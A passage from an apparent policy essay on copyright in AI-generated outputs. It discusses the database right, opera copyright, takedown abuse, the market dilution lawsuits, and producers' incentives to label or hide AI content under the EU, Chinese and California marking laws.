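The effect of Ukraine's 25-year right in AI outputs is very difficult to observe. The right arises when the program generates the object, without an application, so official filings would not show how many outputs it covers. ChatGPT appeared at almost the same time as the law and would have raised AI output in Ukraine anyway. Russia's full-scale invasion, which began about nine months before parliament adopted the law, had also disrupted work, electricity supplies and advertising. A simple comparison of 2022 with 2023 could not separate these effects from the law's.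 Ukrainian producers who sell abroad face the same difficulty as British ones, because the right does not stop copying in countries such as the United States.

### Europe's database right

The best evidence on the effects of a new right for material that ordinary copyright leaves out comes from databases. In 1996 the European Union created a 15-year right for anyone who makes a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents. It was meant to encourage investment and help European companies catch up with American ones. The United States had no such right, and in *Feist*, the telephone directory case, its Supreme Court had ruled out copyright based on effort alone.

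The European Commission reviewed the database right in 2005 by counting entries in the *Gale Directory of Databases*, a commercial listing. European countries had 3,092 entries in 1998, as the first member states were putting the right into law, and 4,085 in 2001, before falling to 3,095 in 2004. Europe produced about one database for every two American ones in 1996, but only one for every three in 2004. The Commission called the right's economic effect "unproven".

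Publishers nevertheless told the Commission that the right was important to their business. The Commission considered withdrawing it but left it in place. A second evaluation, in 2018, still found the effect on investment unproven, and the right remained in force. Companies that hold an exclusive right have a strong reason to defend it whether or not it has increased production. A government that created one for AI outputs might have similar trouble removing it.

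The directory count measures the number of databases, not their size or quality, and its 2001 peak coincided with the end of the dot-com boom. In November 2004, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the database right by holding that the investment must go into collecting existing data, not creating new data. The early figures therefore cover a period when companies may have expected broader protection than they eventually received.

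Databases are a useful comparison with AI outputs because they were a favourable case for the incentive argument. A good legal or chemical database costs a great deal to build and very little to copy, which is the problem exclusive rights are meant to solve. If the database right had no visible effect, a right in AI articles that cost a cent each seems unlikely to lead to many that people wouldn't otherwise make. The analogy is much weaker for games or films based on AI material, which still need a large investment after generation.

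The European Parliament repeated the investment argument in 2020, saying that AI outputs must have intellectual property protection to encourage investment. According to Kamocki and colleagues, the Commission later replied that AI-generated works did not need specific legislation.

### Copyright and Italian opera

Copyright can increase output substantially when it is new and the work is expensive. The evidence comes from *Copyrights and Creativity* (Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser, 2020), which compares opera in Italian states with and without copyright. French rule brought copyright to Lombardy and Venetia in 1801. States that came under French influence after 1804 received Napoleon's new civil code, which contained no copyright. The timing of French victories had nothing to do with opera, so the comparison is almost like an experiment.

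Giorcelli and Moser collected data on 2,598 operas that premiered in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. After 1801, the number of new operas rose significantly more in the states with copyright than in the others. More of the new operas were also good, judged by their popularity at the time and how long they stayed in the repertoire. Later extensions of the copyright term had much less effect.

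Before copyright, a theatre usually paid a composer once, for the premiere, and other theatres could then perform the opera without paying. Copyright let composers earn from repeat performances, and Giorcelli and Moser found that operas that premiered where the law applied had many more of them. Yang and Zhang cite the study as evidence that copyright encourages creativity by increasing payments to authors.

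Composers also moved to the states with copyright, so some of the measured gain came from other parts of Italy. A law covering the whole peninsula would probably have added fewer operas than the comparison suggests. AI producers can move more easily, because they need only open an account on another platform. If one country or website began to protect AI outputs, the number of works produced there might rise partly because uploaders moved from elsewhere.

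An opera is more like an AI-generated character licensed for ten years than an AI-generated article. Composers spent weeks or months on an opera, and a popular one could earn money for decades, so the right to later income mattered a lot. Most AI songs and web pages earn nearly all their money from the first few visits or plays, if they earn any. The opera study is therefore good evidence that ownership would increase some kinds of AI-assisted work, but very little evidence that it would increase bulk content.

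Ownership can also reduce output by people who want to build on a work. During the Second World War, an American programme let publishers reprint German-owned science books, and Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser found that the cheaper copies led to more new research citing those books. Abhishek Nagaraj found that Wikipedia editors reused more from digitised magazines whose copyright had expired than from those still protected. Uncopyrighted AI pictures might likewise encourage new work, although the gain is probably smaller because anyone can generate another picture in seconds.

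### China and the study that would settle the question

None of the studies described so far compares China's output with that of countries that deny protection. China would be a natural test case because its courts began protecting some AI images in November 2023, but the incentive is modest. The court in Changshu ordered the defendants to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for losses and expenses. That is 20 times the award in *Li v. Liu* but still unlikely to cover the cost of a lawsuit over an ordinary picture.

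A simple comparison of Chinese and American output would not isolate the effect of the ownership rule. The two countries have different platforms, AI models and advertising markets, and AI detectors are less reliable outside English. In September 2025, China also made labelling of AI content compulsory, and the Beijing Internet Court began to ask for complete generation records. Chinese judgments do not bind later courts, so there is no single date from which producers could count on ownership.

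The difference between countries that protect AI outputs and those that deny protection is smaller in practice than their statutes suggest. Kamocki and colleagues point out that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the person named on a work is presumed to be its author until someone proves otherwise. A user who signs a raw AI text can therefore start with much the same legal advantage as a real author. A study that classified countries only by their formal rule would not account for this advantage.

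A pending American case could provide a cleaner test. If the federal court in Colorado rules for Jason Allen, people who only write prompts could suddenly gain a claim to their images. Researchers could then compare sellers of raw outputs with sellers whose heavy editing already gave them rights, before and after the judgment. They could also check pages that earn money only from advertising, where ownership should make almost no difference. If output on those pages rose just as fast, something other than the ruling would be responsible for the increase. An appeal would make the result harder to interpret, because sellers would not know whether their new rights would last.

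The most convincing study would be an experiment run by a large image marketplace. A marketplace can't grant copyright, but it can copy copyright's main effect by removing duplicates of an AI image when the first uploader complains. It could do this for only a random half of its search keywords. Randomising keywords would work better than randomising sellers, because protecting one seller would change the income of competitors who sell similar pictures. The marketplace would then record the number of new AI and human images, and the sales of both, for at least a year.

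Such an experiment could be about the size of Goldberg and Lam's study of stock photographs, which covered 1,840 keywords. If a marketplace split that many keywords into two equal groups, and monthly changes in uploads had a standard deviation of 80% across keywords, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in uploads. Its main weakness is that the protection would apply only within the marketplace. People could still copy the images on other sites, so the estimate would be lower than the full effect of copyright.

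Either design can be used to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in income per item. Li, Cheah and Kim's price result gives the change in income, and the count of projects would give the change in output. In the two content farm examples, the elasticity is 1 for the farm whose earnings tail off slowly and about 0.02 for the farm whose readers run out. A rule that cut producers' income per item by a third would cut AI content by a third at the first elasticity and by less than 1% at the second.

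## Excluding copies, stockpiling claims and suing over outputs

Besides earning more from each item, the owner of the copyright in an AI picture can ask websites to remove copies or demand money from people who post something similar. Authors whose books and pictures were used to train a model can also make claims over its outputs. Some of these uses of copyright would reduce the amount of synthetic content, but others would increase it.

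### Removing copies

If nobody owns an AI picture of a kitchen, fifty furniture shops can each post a copy of it. An American copyright owner can have such copies removed without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website avoids liability for what its users upload if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a takedown notice from the owner. The notice identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender does not have to register the copyright first. If the uploader formally objects, the website can restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender sues.

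An owner of thousands of items cannot search for copies by hand, so large platforms automate the search. On YouTube, an owner gives the Content ID system a reference file. The software converts the file into a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary that still matches after small changes such as cropping, and compares it with every upload. The owner decides in advance whether to block a match, track its views or collect its advertising income. YouTube says owners choose the income for more than 90% of claims, so most claimed copies stay online.

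Takedown also doesn't stop a copier from making a new version. Each of the fifty shops could generate its own kitchen picture for a few cents, and the web would hold fifty similar pictures instead of fifty identical ones. Search engines and AI developers can easily detect identical files and keep one, but similar pictures are much harder to filter out. Excluding copies therefore probably reduces the volume of synthetic content only where people want one particular item, such as a known character or a hit song.

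### How false claims arise

Websites risk a lawsuit if they ignore a valid takedown notice but almost nothing if they obey a false one, so most remove the material without investigating who owns it. American law penalises senders who knowingly misrepresent their rights, but usually not those who make an honest mistake. Someone who reads in OpenAI's terms that users own their output may sincerely believe this includes copyright, and can have a rival's copy of a raw AI image removed despite owning no copyright in it.

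Errors in takedown requests were common before generative AI. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million requests. About 4% of those sampled targeted material that clearly did not match the work in question, and more than a quarter raised doubts about their validity.

Automated matching also fails because a fingerprint shows that two files are alike but not who owns them. In 2018 the Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak received five claims against a ten-hour video of white noise that he had made himself. YouTube reported 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million and won 60% of those disputes, which implies at least 2.2 million wrong claims. The true number is probably higher, since many people do not bother to dispute a claim.

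YouTube requires claimants to hold exclusive rights in a reference file, but it relies heavily on what they declare. A producer who registered thousands of AI tracks could collect income from other people's similar recordings until those people objected. The producer would then have a reason to make more tracks even if nobody listened to them.

### Collecting claims in advance

In 2020 Damien Riehl, a lawyer and programmer, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, showed how large a collection of claims could become. Their project, All the Music, generated every twelve-note melody that uses only the eight notes of a major scale from one C to the next. The total is

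8¹² = 68,719,476,736

melodies. Their program produced about 300,000 a second, a rate at which the whole set takes less than three days. The two men are also musicians, and they released the melodies freely because they wanted to help songwriters facing lawsuits over accidental resemblance.

A less generous owner might have tried to charge every songwriter whose tune appeared on the list. In the United States the claim would probably fail at once, because listing every combination involves no creative choice about any of them. Ukraine's special right, which requires no such choice, might cover the melodies that differ from existing tunes.

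Another safeguard in ordinary copyright is that the owner must prove copying. Unlike a patent, a copyright does not bind someone who independently creates the same thing, such as a songwriter who arrives at an existing tune alone. Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Nobody has access to melodies on a private hard drive, so anyone collecting claims would need to publish the collection widely, which adds material that no reader or listener wants to the shared information pool.

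The independent-creation defence is weaker when the earlier work has circulated widely. In 1976 a judge held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" after finding that he had subconsciously copied the hit "He's So Fine". In 2019 a jury awarded $2.8 million against Katy Perry and her collaborators over an eight-note phrase, after the plaintiffs pointed to millions of online plays of their own song. The trial judge threw out the verdict. An appeals court agreed in 2022 because the phrase combined only commonplace elements and so lacked originality, not because the plaintiffs had failed to prove access.

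Generative models could weaken the defence further. If a published collection is part of a model's training data, its owner can argue that the model had access to all of it. The user does not know what the model was trained on and cannot easily show that the tune came from somewhere else. The defence also does not help against an automated match until the uploader disputes it, and some people will pay a small demand because a lawyer would cost more.

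Exhaustive collections are possible only for short works. If each word in a 100-word paragraph had two plausible choices, there would be about 10³⁰ versions. Listing them at 300,000 a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. A collector of articles or detailed pictures would have to guess what others will make, or wait for people to copy directly.

### What Chinese awards imply

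Chinese courts have awarded 500 yuan (*Li v. Liu*), 4,000 yuan (Wuhan) and 10,000 yuan (Changshu) for the copying of single AI images. At these amounts, a business that collected such images and sued over each one would probably lose money.

Demanding payment without going to court is cheaper than suing, and this business already exists for photographs. The picture agency Visual China Group was known for pursuing websites that used its images without a licence. In 2019 it offered the first photograph of a black hole as its own, although the astronomers had let anyone reuse it with credit. The agency apologised and took its site offline for a time. An image generator could fill a similar library for very little money.

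The records that Chinese courts now require make such a library harder to defend. Spending only one minute making distinctive choices about each of a million pictures would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. But the records matter only when a case reaches court, and someone who pays an early demand never sees them.

### When an output depends on an earlier work

Copyright owners can also sue over AI outputs, usually by showing that an output is substantially similar to their work. In 2024 a Guangzhou court awarded 10,000 yuan against a service whose generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Hangzhou court awarded 30,000 yuan against a platform on which users shared add-on models for drawing him. These rulings restrict pictures of Ultraman, but users can still ask for a superhero who doesn't resemble an existing character, and copyright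 does not protect style.

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose a different test, which no court has adopted. Under this test, an output infringes on an existing work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. An imitation of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* could then infringe without repeating a sentence, while a close lookalike could be lawful if the model could have produced it from other works.

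The two economists treat each work as a point in space and a model's training data as a set of points, C. A generator, g, turns that set into g(C), everything the model can make. It must satisfy three conditions: it can reproduce the works it has, more works never reduce what it can make, and running it on its own outputs adds nothing new. An output x infringes on a work c when

x is in g(C) but not in g(C without c)

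and it is permissible if it infringes on no work at all.

Suppose that five novels lie on a line from spare to ornate prose, at positions 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, and that the model can write anything between two existing novels, so its range runs from 0 to 10. Without the novel at 0, the range would start at 1, so everything below 1 depends on that novel. Likewise, everything above 9 depends on the novel at 10. The remaining 80% of the range is permissible, and the novelists at 1, 5 and 9 have no claims.

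Now suppose someone publishes an infringing output at 0.5 and the developer trains on it. The model could then reach 0.5 without the novel at 0, so the novelist's claim shrinks by half. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the training data always enlarges the permissible set. Mass-produced imitations therefore weaken the original authors' claims, and a rule adopted after the imitations spread has much less effect.

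Whether the limit fades as the stock of works grows depends on how often someone makes a work very unlike the rest. If the distribution is light-tailed, meaning that such works become exponentially rarer the more extreme they are, the permissible share of outputs approaches 100%, because almost every output can be reached by several routes and no single work is essential. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, very unusual works keep appearing, and a substantial share of outputs can still infringe however many works exist.

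The share of the range that infringes can shrink slowly as the number of works grows. If positions along the line follow an exponential distribution, a standard light-tailed case, roughly 13% of the range infringes with 1,000 works and 7% with a million. If they follow a very heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with an exponent of 1, about half the range infringes on average with either number of works.

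Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may be close to the light-tailed case, and avant-garde art and literary fiction to the heavy-tailed one. They offer no measurements, and evidence that a few works earn most of the money does not show which case a field falls into, because a bestseller can be quite conventional. The test would also be hard to apply. Retraining a large model without one book is usually too expensive, so courts would need approximate methods or comparisons with models that were not trained on the book.

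Authors who sue together would have stronger claims. If one person owned the novels at both 9 and 10, removing them would cut the model's range to 5. The joint claim would cover half of everything the model can write, while separate claims would cover only a tenth. But even a generous version of the rule would do little about bulk content, because an air fryer guide resembles thousands of others and so depends on none of them in particular.

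### Market dilution

A theory called market dilution concerns the copies that developers make when they train a model. It does not require any output to resemble or depend on a particular work. American law excuses some unauthorised copying as fair use, which judges assess by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. The dispute is whether that market effect includes competition from new works that do not copy existing ones.

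The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, concluded that market dilution counts as harm in a fair use analysis. The Office reasoned that the statute covers any "effect" on the potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI generation threaten to dilute markets for the kinds of work used in training. If thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on. The Office also said that AI music can dilute royalty pools and that imitations of a writer's style can compete with the writer. It admitted that the question was "uncharted territory".

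A month later, Judge Vince Chhabria made the argument central to his opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria expected AI-generated books to do little harm to Robert Caro's celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson, but real harm to lesser-known biographies of him. He thought typical romance and spy novels were vulnerable too, and was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* also quotes his fear that AI books could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

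Meta still won because the thirteen authors suing it had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence that Llama's outputs would harm sales of their books. Chhabria limited the ruling to them and predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence would often succeed. Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the dilution theory in a case against Anthropic. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching children does not let one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

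As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether dilution counts. In September the Third Circuit ruled against a legal research company that had trained a search tool on a rival's summaries of court decisions. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the company sought to compete directly with the rival, and that its tool only returned passages from existing opinions. The decision therefore offers little guidance on a flood of new works, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test its reach almost immediately.

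The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined lawsuits of newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside parties, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The federal government has sided with OpenAI. On 1 September it called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also argued that mandatory paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

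Opponents of the theory mainly argue that copyright protects a work from copying, not from competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Stein that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, cannot keep rival romances off the market. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that employs Kang and favours broad fair use, warned that a rule made for AI would spread beyond it. Both are right that copyright does not stop readers from choosing another book. Supporters can answer that the defendant in these cases did copy the books, during training, and that the dispute is over which consequences of that copying count.

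In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that individual rights are poorly suited to a collective harm. Removing one novel from the training data would hardly change the number of AI novels on sale, so it is difficult to say how much the use of that novel harmed its author. Sag supports neither party and accepts that a narrower kind of indirect substitution could count in some cases. Under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, judges must consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, which partly addresses this problem. On that approach, the harm from training on all novels matters even if each one contributes very little.

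It is also unclear whether the harm exists. Lawfare argues that new media have often enlarged markets and raised the value of older works, so courts should not presume that AI will do the opposite. Of the two studies of Amazon's ebooks, only the one on genre fiction found signs of harm to human authors.

A win for authors on dilution might not reduce the volume of synthetic content. Chhabria expects most developers who lose to pay for licences and continue. According to his order, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences and estimated its 2025 revenue from generative AI at $2 billion to $3 billion. If a developer spent $100 million every year and passed it all on to customers, prices would rise by 3% to 5%. A content farm paying one cent per article would then pay at most 1.05 cents. In the earlier examples, the farm whose earnings tail off slowly would cut its daily output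 from 1,000 articles to about 950, and the farm whose readers run out would cut at most one article.

Large damages or an order to withdraw a model would have a bigger effect, but people could keep using copies of free models such as Llama that they had already downloaded. Dilution also gives developers a reason to be wary of copyright in raw outputs, because if ownership led their customers to publish more, it would strengthen the evidence of market harm against the developers.

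## Why producers label or hide AI content

American copyright law gives producers a reason not to disclose that a model made a picture. The producer usually knows whether one did, but a rival who wants to copy the picture, a judge who must decide who owns it and a buyer who would rather have a real photograph also need to know.

### The duty to disclose when registering

A U.S. copyright registration excludes the AI material that applicants must disclose, but an applicant who does not disclose it gets a certificate that appears to cover the whole work. The U.S. Copyright Office cannot reliably detect these omissions. It learned about the Midjourney images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* only because the artist had talked about them in public. Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *AI and the visual arts*, conclude from this that artists have a reason not to report AI material. They add that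 some omissions will be sincere, since an artist who directed a model closely may consider the result her own work.

The penalties for a false application are mild. An applicant who knowingly lies about an important fact faces a fine of up to $2,500, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knew of an error that would have led the Office to refuse it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses such an error, so an applicant who believes that prompting is authorship risks little.

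In the volume that Lutes edited for the Office, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel explain that applicants tell the truth only if the expected penalty for lying is high enough. That penalty depends on how likely the Office is to detect the lie and on the consequences if it does. If nobody can tell an AI work from a human one, the chance of detection is effectively zero. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that courts could look at records made during the creative process, as Chinese courts now do, but warn that this might cost more than it is worth.

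### When hiding pays

A producer who cares only about money hides AI use if

V + D > q × F

where V is the value of the protection that disclosure would forfeit, and D is the buyers' discount, the income lost because people pay less for work they know is AI-made. The chance of getting caught is q, and F is everything the producer loses if that happens.

Suppose copyright protection for an illustrated guide is worth $150 to its producer, buyers pay $80 less if the producer discloses that it contains AI material, the chance of detection is 2%, and getting caught costs $5,000. Hiding the AI material has an expected cost of $100. If the law denies copyright in AI material, disclosure costs $230, so the producer hides it. If the law grants copyright, disclosure costs only the $80 discount, so the producer discloses.

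| Chance of detection | Expected cost of hiding | If the law denies copyright | If the law grants copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 | Hides | Hides |
| 2% | $100 | Hides | Discloses |
| 5% | $250 | Discloses | Discloses |

The ownership rule affects whether a producer discloses or hides AI content only when the chance of detection is between 1.6% and 4.6%. Under either rule, the producer hides it below that range and discloses it above. A producer with full protection would switch from disclosing to hiding if the chance of detection fell from 2% to 1.5%.

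The result also depends on where the $5,000 comes from. If it is the cost of lying to the Copyright Office, granting copyright to AI outputs unconditionally would remove it, because the Office would no longer have a reason to ask about AI. The producer would then lose $80 by disclosing and almost nothing by staying silent. An unconditional right therefore removes one motive for hiding AI use, but any duty to label has to come from a marketplace's rules or a separate law.

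Producers who never register anything can still lose by disclosing, because rivals can use the labels to identify files they may copy. But copying does little harm to a content farm that earns its money from advertising, and V is close to zero for it. The ownership rule hardly affects its decision to label, which depends on whether labels drive readers away and whether anyone enforces labeling.

### How much a label costs

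The best evidence that labels lower the value of art comes from experiments that show people the same picture under different labels. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports six of them, with 2,965 participants. In one, 119 people rated 28 images, half of which were randomly chosen to carry an AI label. They rated the AI-labelled images lower on every measure, and the gap was largest for how expensive the images seemed. More than 70% said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

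The penalty shrank in a separate experiment in which each group saw only one kind of label. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and price but no longer affected ratings of colour or complexity. This suggests that an AI label lowers buyers' opinion of a picture more in a shop that displays handmade and AI pictures together than in one that sells only AI pictures. However, participants only rated the pictures and did not spend their own money.

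Market data are closer to real decisions but harder to interpret. Hwang and Yang (2025), in *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure*, collected records from 2024 for 7,149 creative freelancers on Upwork and Behance, and for 2,000 Upwork freelancers in non-creative work. Creative workers who declared AI use earned less per project than those who did not, even with similar numbers of followers. In non-creative work, people who advertised AI skills earned more per project, so for them D is negative and disclosure pays.

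The gap among creative workers may partly reflect which freelancers disclose AI use. Those who mentioned AI had fewer followers, and their portfolios scored lower on a computer measure of visual appeal. About 110 creative freelancers offered some services with AI and others without it, and they charged about the same for both. These sellers would probably charge less for AI work if clients strongly disliked it, but the group is small, the estimate is imprecise, and asking prices do not show how many clients turned the offer down.

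Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that an AI label made people in Britain and the United States less likely to believe or share a headline, even when it was true and written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole piece without supervision. A newspaper that labeled an article because a chatbot had tidied one paragraph would therefore lose more trust than its use of AI warranted, unless the label explained what the chatbot had done.

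Disclosure can hurt producers far more in a sales conversation. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a chatbot sold financial products about as well as experienced staff when customers were not told it was a machine. Telling them at the start of the conversation cut purchases by about 80%.

Platforms can add to the discount. Spotify's "AI Persona" badge will keep an artist's music out of recommendations. If the badge relies on what artists declare, honest uploaders will lose an audience that dishonest ones keep. Deezer relies on its own detector, so uploaders gain from staying silent only if the detector misses their music.

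Labels on some items can also make unlabelled items more credible. Several studies reviewed in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) find that once people expect AI content to be labelled, they are more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. A producer may therefore gain more from hiding its use of AI as more producers disclose theirs.

### How many producers disclose

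By January 2025, the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works with disclosed AI material. Even if all of them were books registered in 2024, they would make up less than 1% of that year's 156,000 registrations of books and similar texts. AI text appeared in up to 45% of new Amazon ebooks in 2024, but self-publishers rarely register their books, so the gap between these percentages does not show how many applicants lied about using AI.

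Amazon does not show customers what publishers tell it about AI, so a truthful answer does not lower what buyers will pay. None of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied carried a disclosure of AI text, although the detector found some in 37% of them. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to declare their use of AI since August 2023 and publishes their answers on each project's page under "Use of AI", as *How to Disclose?* (2026) describes. Creators there risk more by answering truthfully, because potential backers can see the answer.

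American newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied Pangram's detector to 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles. In 96.5% of cases the author had not disclosed any AI use, and in 94% the publisher had not either.

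Economists disclose AI use almost as rarely, although they give their working papers away and have no copyright income to protect. According to *AI and the research assistant* (2026), only about one in eight papers whose prose resembled AI writing disclosed any AI use. This comparison is rough because the detector measures resemblance, and it flagged only about one in seven of the papers that did disclose AI use, perhaps because many authors had used AI for data or code. Still, low disclosure among people with nothing to gain from copyright suggests that reputation, or simply the lack of any pressure to disclose, can keep AI use hidden, and granting copyright would not change either.

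### Laws that require labels whoever owns the work

The European Union, China and California now require marks on AI content, regardless of who owns the output. In the condition above, these laws raise F and sometimes q but don't change V.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate. Professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes, and also AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, and those that fail to do so now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

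The law's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2026) summary of the European Commission's July guidelines, it includes realistic content resembling something that could plausibly exist, if people would wrongly take it for authentic. A shop that passes off a synthetic photograph of a kitchen as a real one would probably have to label it. The duty to label text is much narrower. It covers information on matters of public interest, which probably excludes air fryer guides and romance novels. News articles are covered, but IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes an exception for articles that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. The content farms NewsGuard identifies publish without proper checking, so they should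 not qualify, but a farm could name an editor and claim that it does.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate a month later. Providers that sign it commit to several layers of marking, starting with digitally signed metadata stored inside the file, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney and the music generator Suno had not signed, but the law still applies to them in Europe.

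Text loses its file's metadata when someone copies it out, so it needs a different kind of mark. To watermark text, a provider makes its model favour certain words in a pattern that the provider's software can test for. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its model Claude. Rewriting a watermarked article with another model can weaken or erase the pattern.

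China has required AI text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded marks since September 2025, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The state news agency also reports that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts by early September 2026. That campaign covers impersonation, false information and sexual content, so the totals do not measure enforcement of the labelling rule. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) reports that the internet regulator included a labelling case among the examples it published on 15 September.

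California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state revised it eight weeks later. Providers must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio and offer a free tool that can read it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the original law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, while the revised law covers any generator the public in California can use. It also explains that providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. Neither version requires marks on text, so the law does not reach most content farms or any of the Amazon novels.

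A hidden mark does not put off buyers, because they cannot see it. That will change in California on 1 January 2027, when large platforms must start showing users the provenance data they find, which record where a file came from and whether a model made or altered it. Platforms must also stop removing these data.

### Whether marks and labels reach the viewer

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether the marks that AI tools add to their output lead platforms to label it for viewers. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried marks that freely available tools could read, and the researchers did not try to remove them. A day later the platforms had labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok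 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. In an earlier test with fewer tools, the publication Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone. Only those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read survived. Anyone who downloads such a video and posts it elsewhere may therefore share an unmarked file without meaning to hide anything.

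Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what ordinary users post. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI-related words and terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of them judged a sample of 500 by eye. Of the posts they identified as deepfakes, 33% carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small and experts can misjudge a realistic video, so the true labelled share could be somewhat higher or lower.

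The law cannot easily control what happens before a file reaches a platform, because people can run free image models on their own computers and switch off the code that adds a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a study of 50 widely used image generators, found adequate marking in only a minority of them before the European marking duty began.

Platforms may also have little reason to look hard for hidden AI content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that takes a share of what creators earn and can punish those who conceal AI use. Viewers value AI content less when it is labelled, and less still when the platform exposes concealment. In the paper's charts, detection is 60% accurate and exposure reduces the value by a further fifth. Without a penalty, a creator whose AI-made work is as good as human work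 does best to hide the AI use if a label would lower the work's value by more than 23%. A penalty equal to a fifth of the work's value raises that threshold to 46%.

Wu and colleagues find that the platform's best penalty for hiding AI content is high when that content is poor and falls to zero once it is very good, because labels then mostly reduce the viewing that the platform earns from. Their model leaves out fines from regulators, which would favor a higher penalty. Copyright has no role in the model, yet creators in it still hide their AI content.

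When no mark survives, detection has to rely on the content itself. The chance of getting caught is then the chance that somebody checks multiplied by the chance that the check works. At the 73% catch rate of Pangram's free detector, checking about one work in 37 gives a 2% chance of detection. Checking one in 15 would raise it to 4.9%, enough in the example above to make the producer disclose even without copyright.

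Detector errors limit how far an authority can go in this direction. Checking one in 15 of the year's 156,000 text registrations means about 10,400 checks. If people wrote half of those works, the free version, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, would flag about 50 innocent authors. The commercial version has a far lower rate and would probably flag one or none. Both rates come from web pages and could be worse for poems or scientific papers. A detector also cannot show whether a person rewrote a draft enough to own the copyright, so a flag could justify asking an applicant for records but would hardly justify a $5,000 penalty.

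### Protection in exchange for a label

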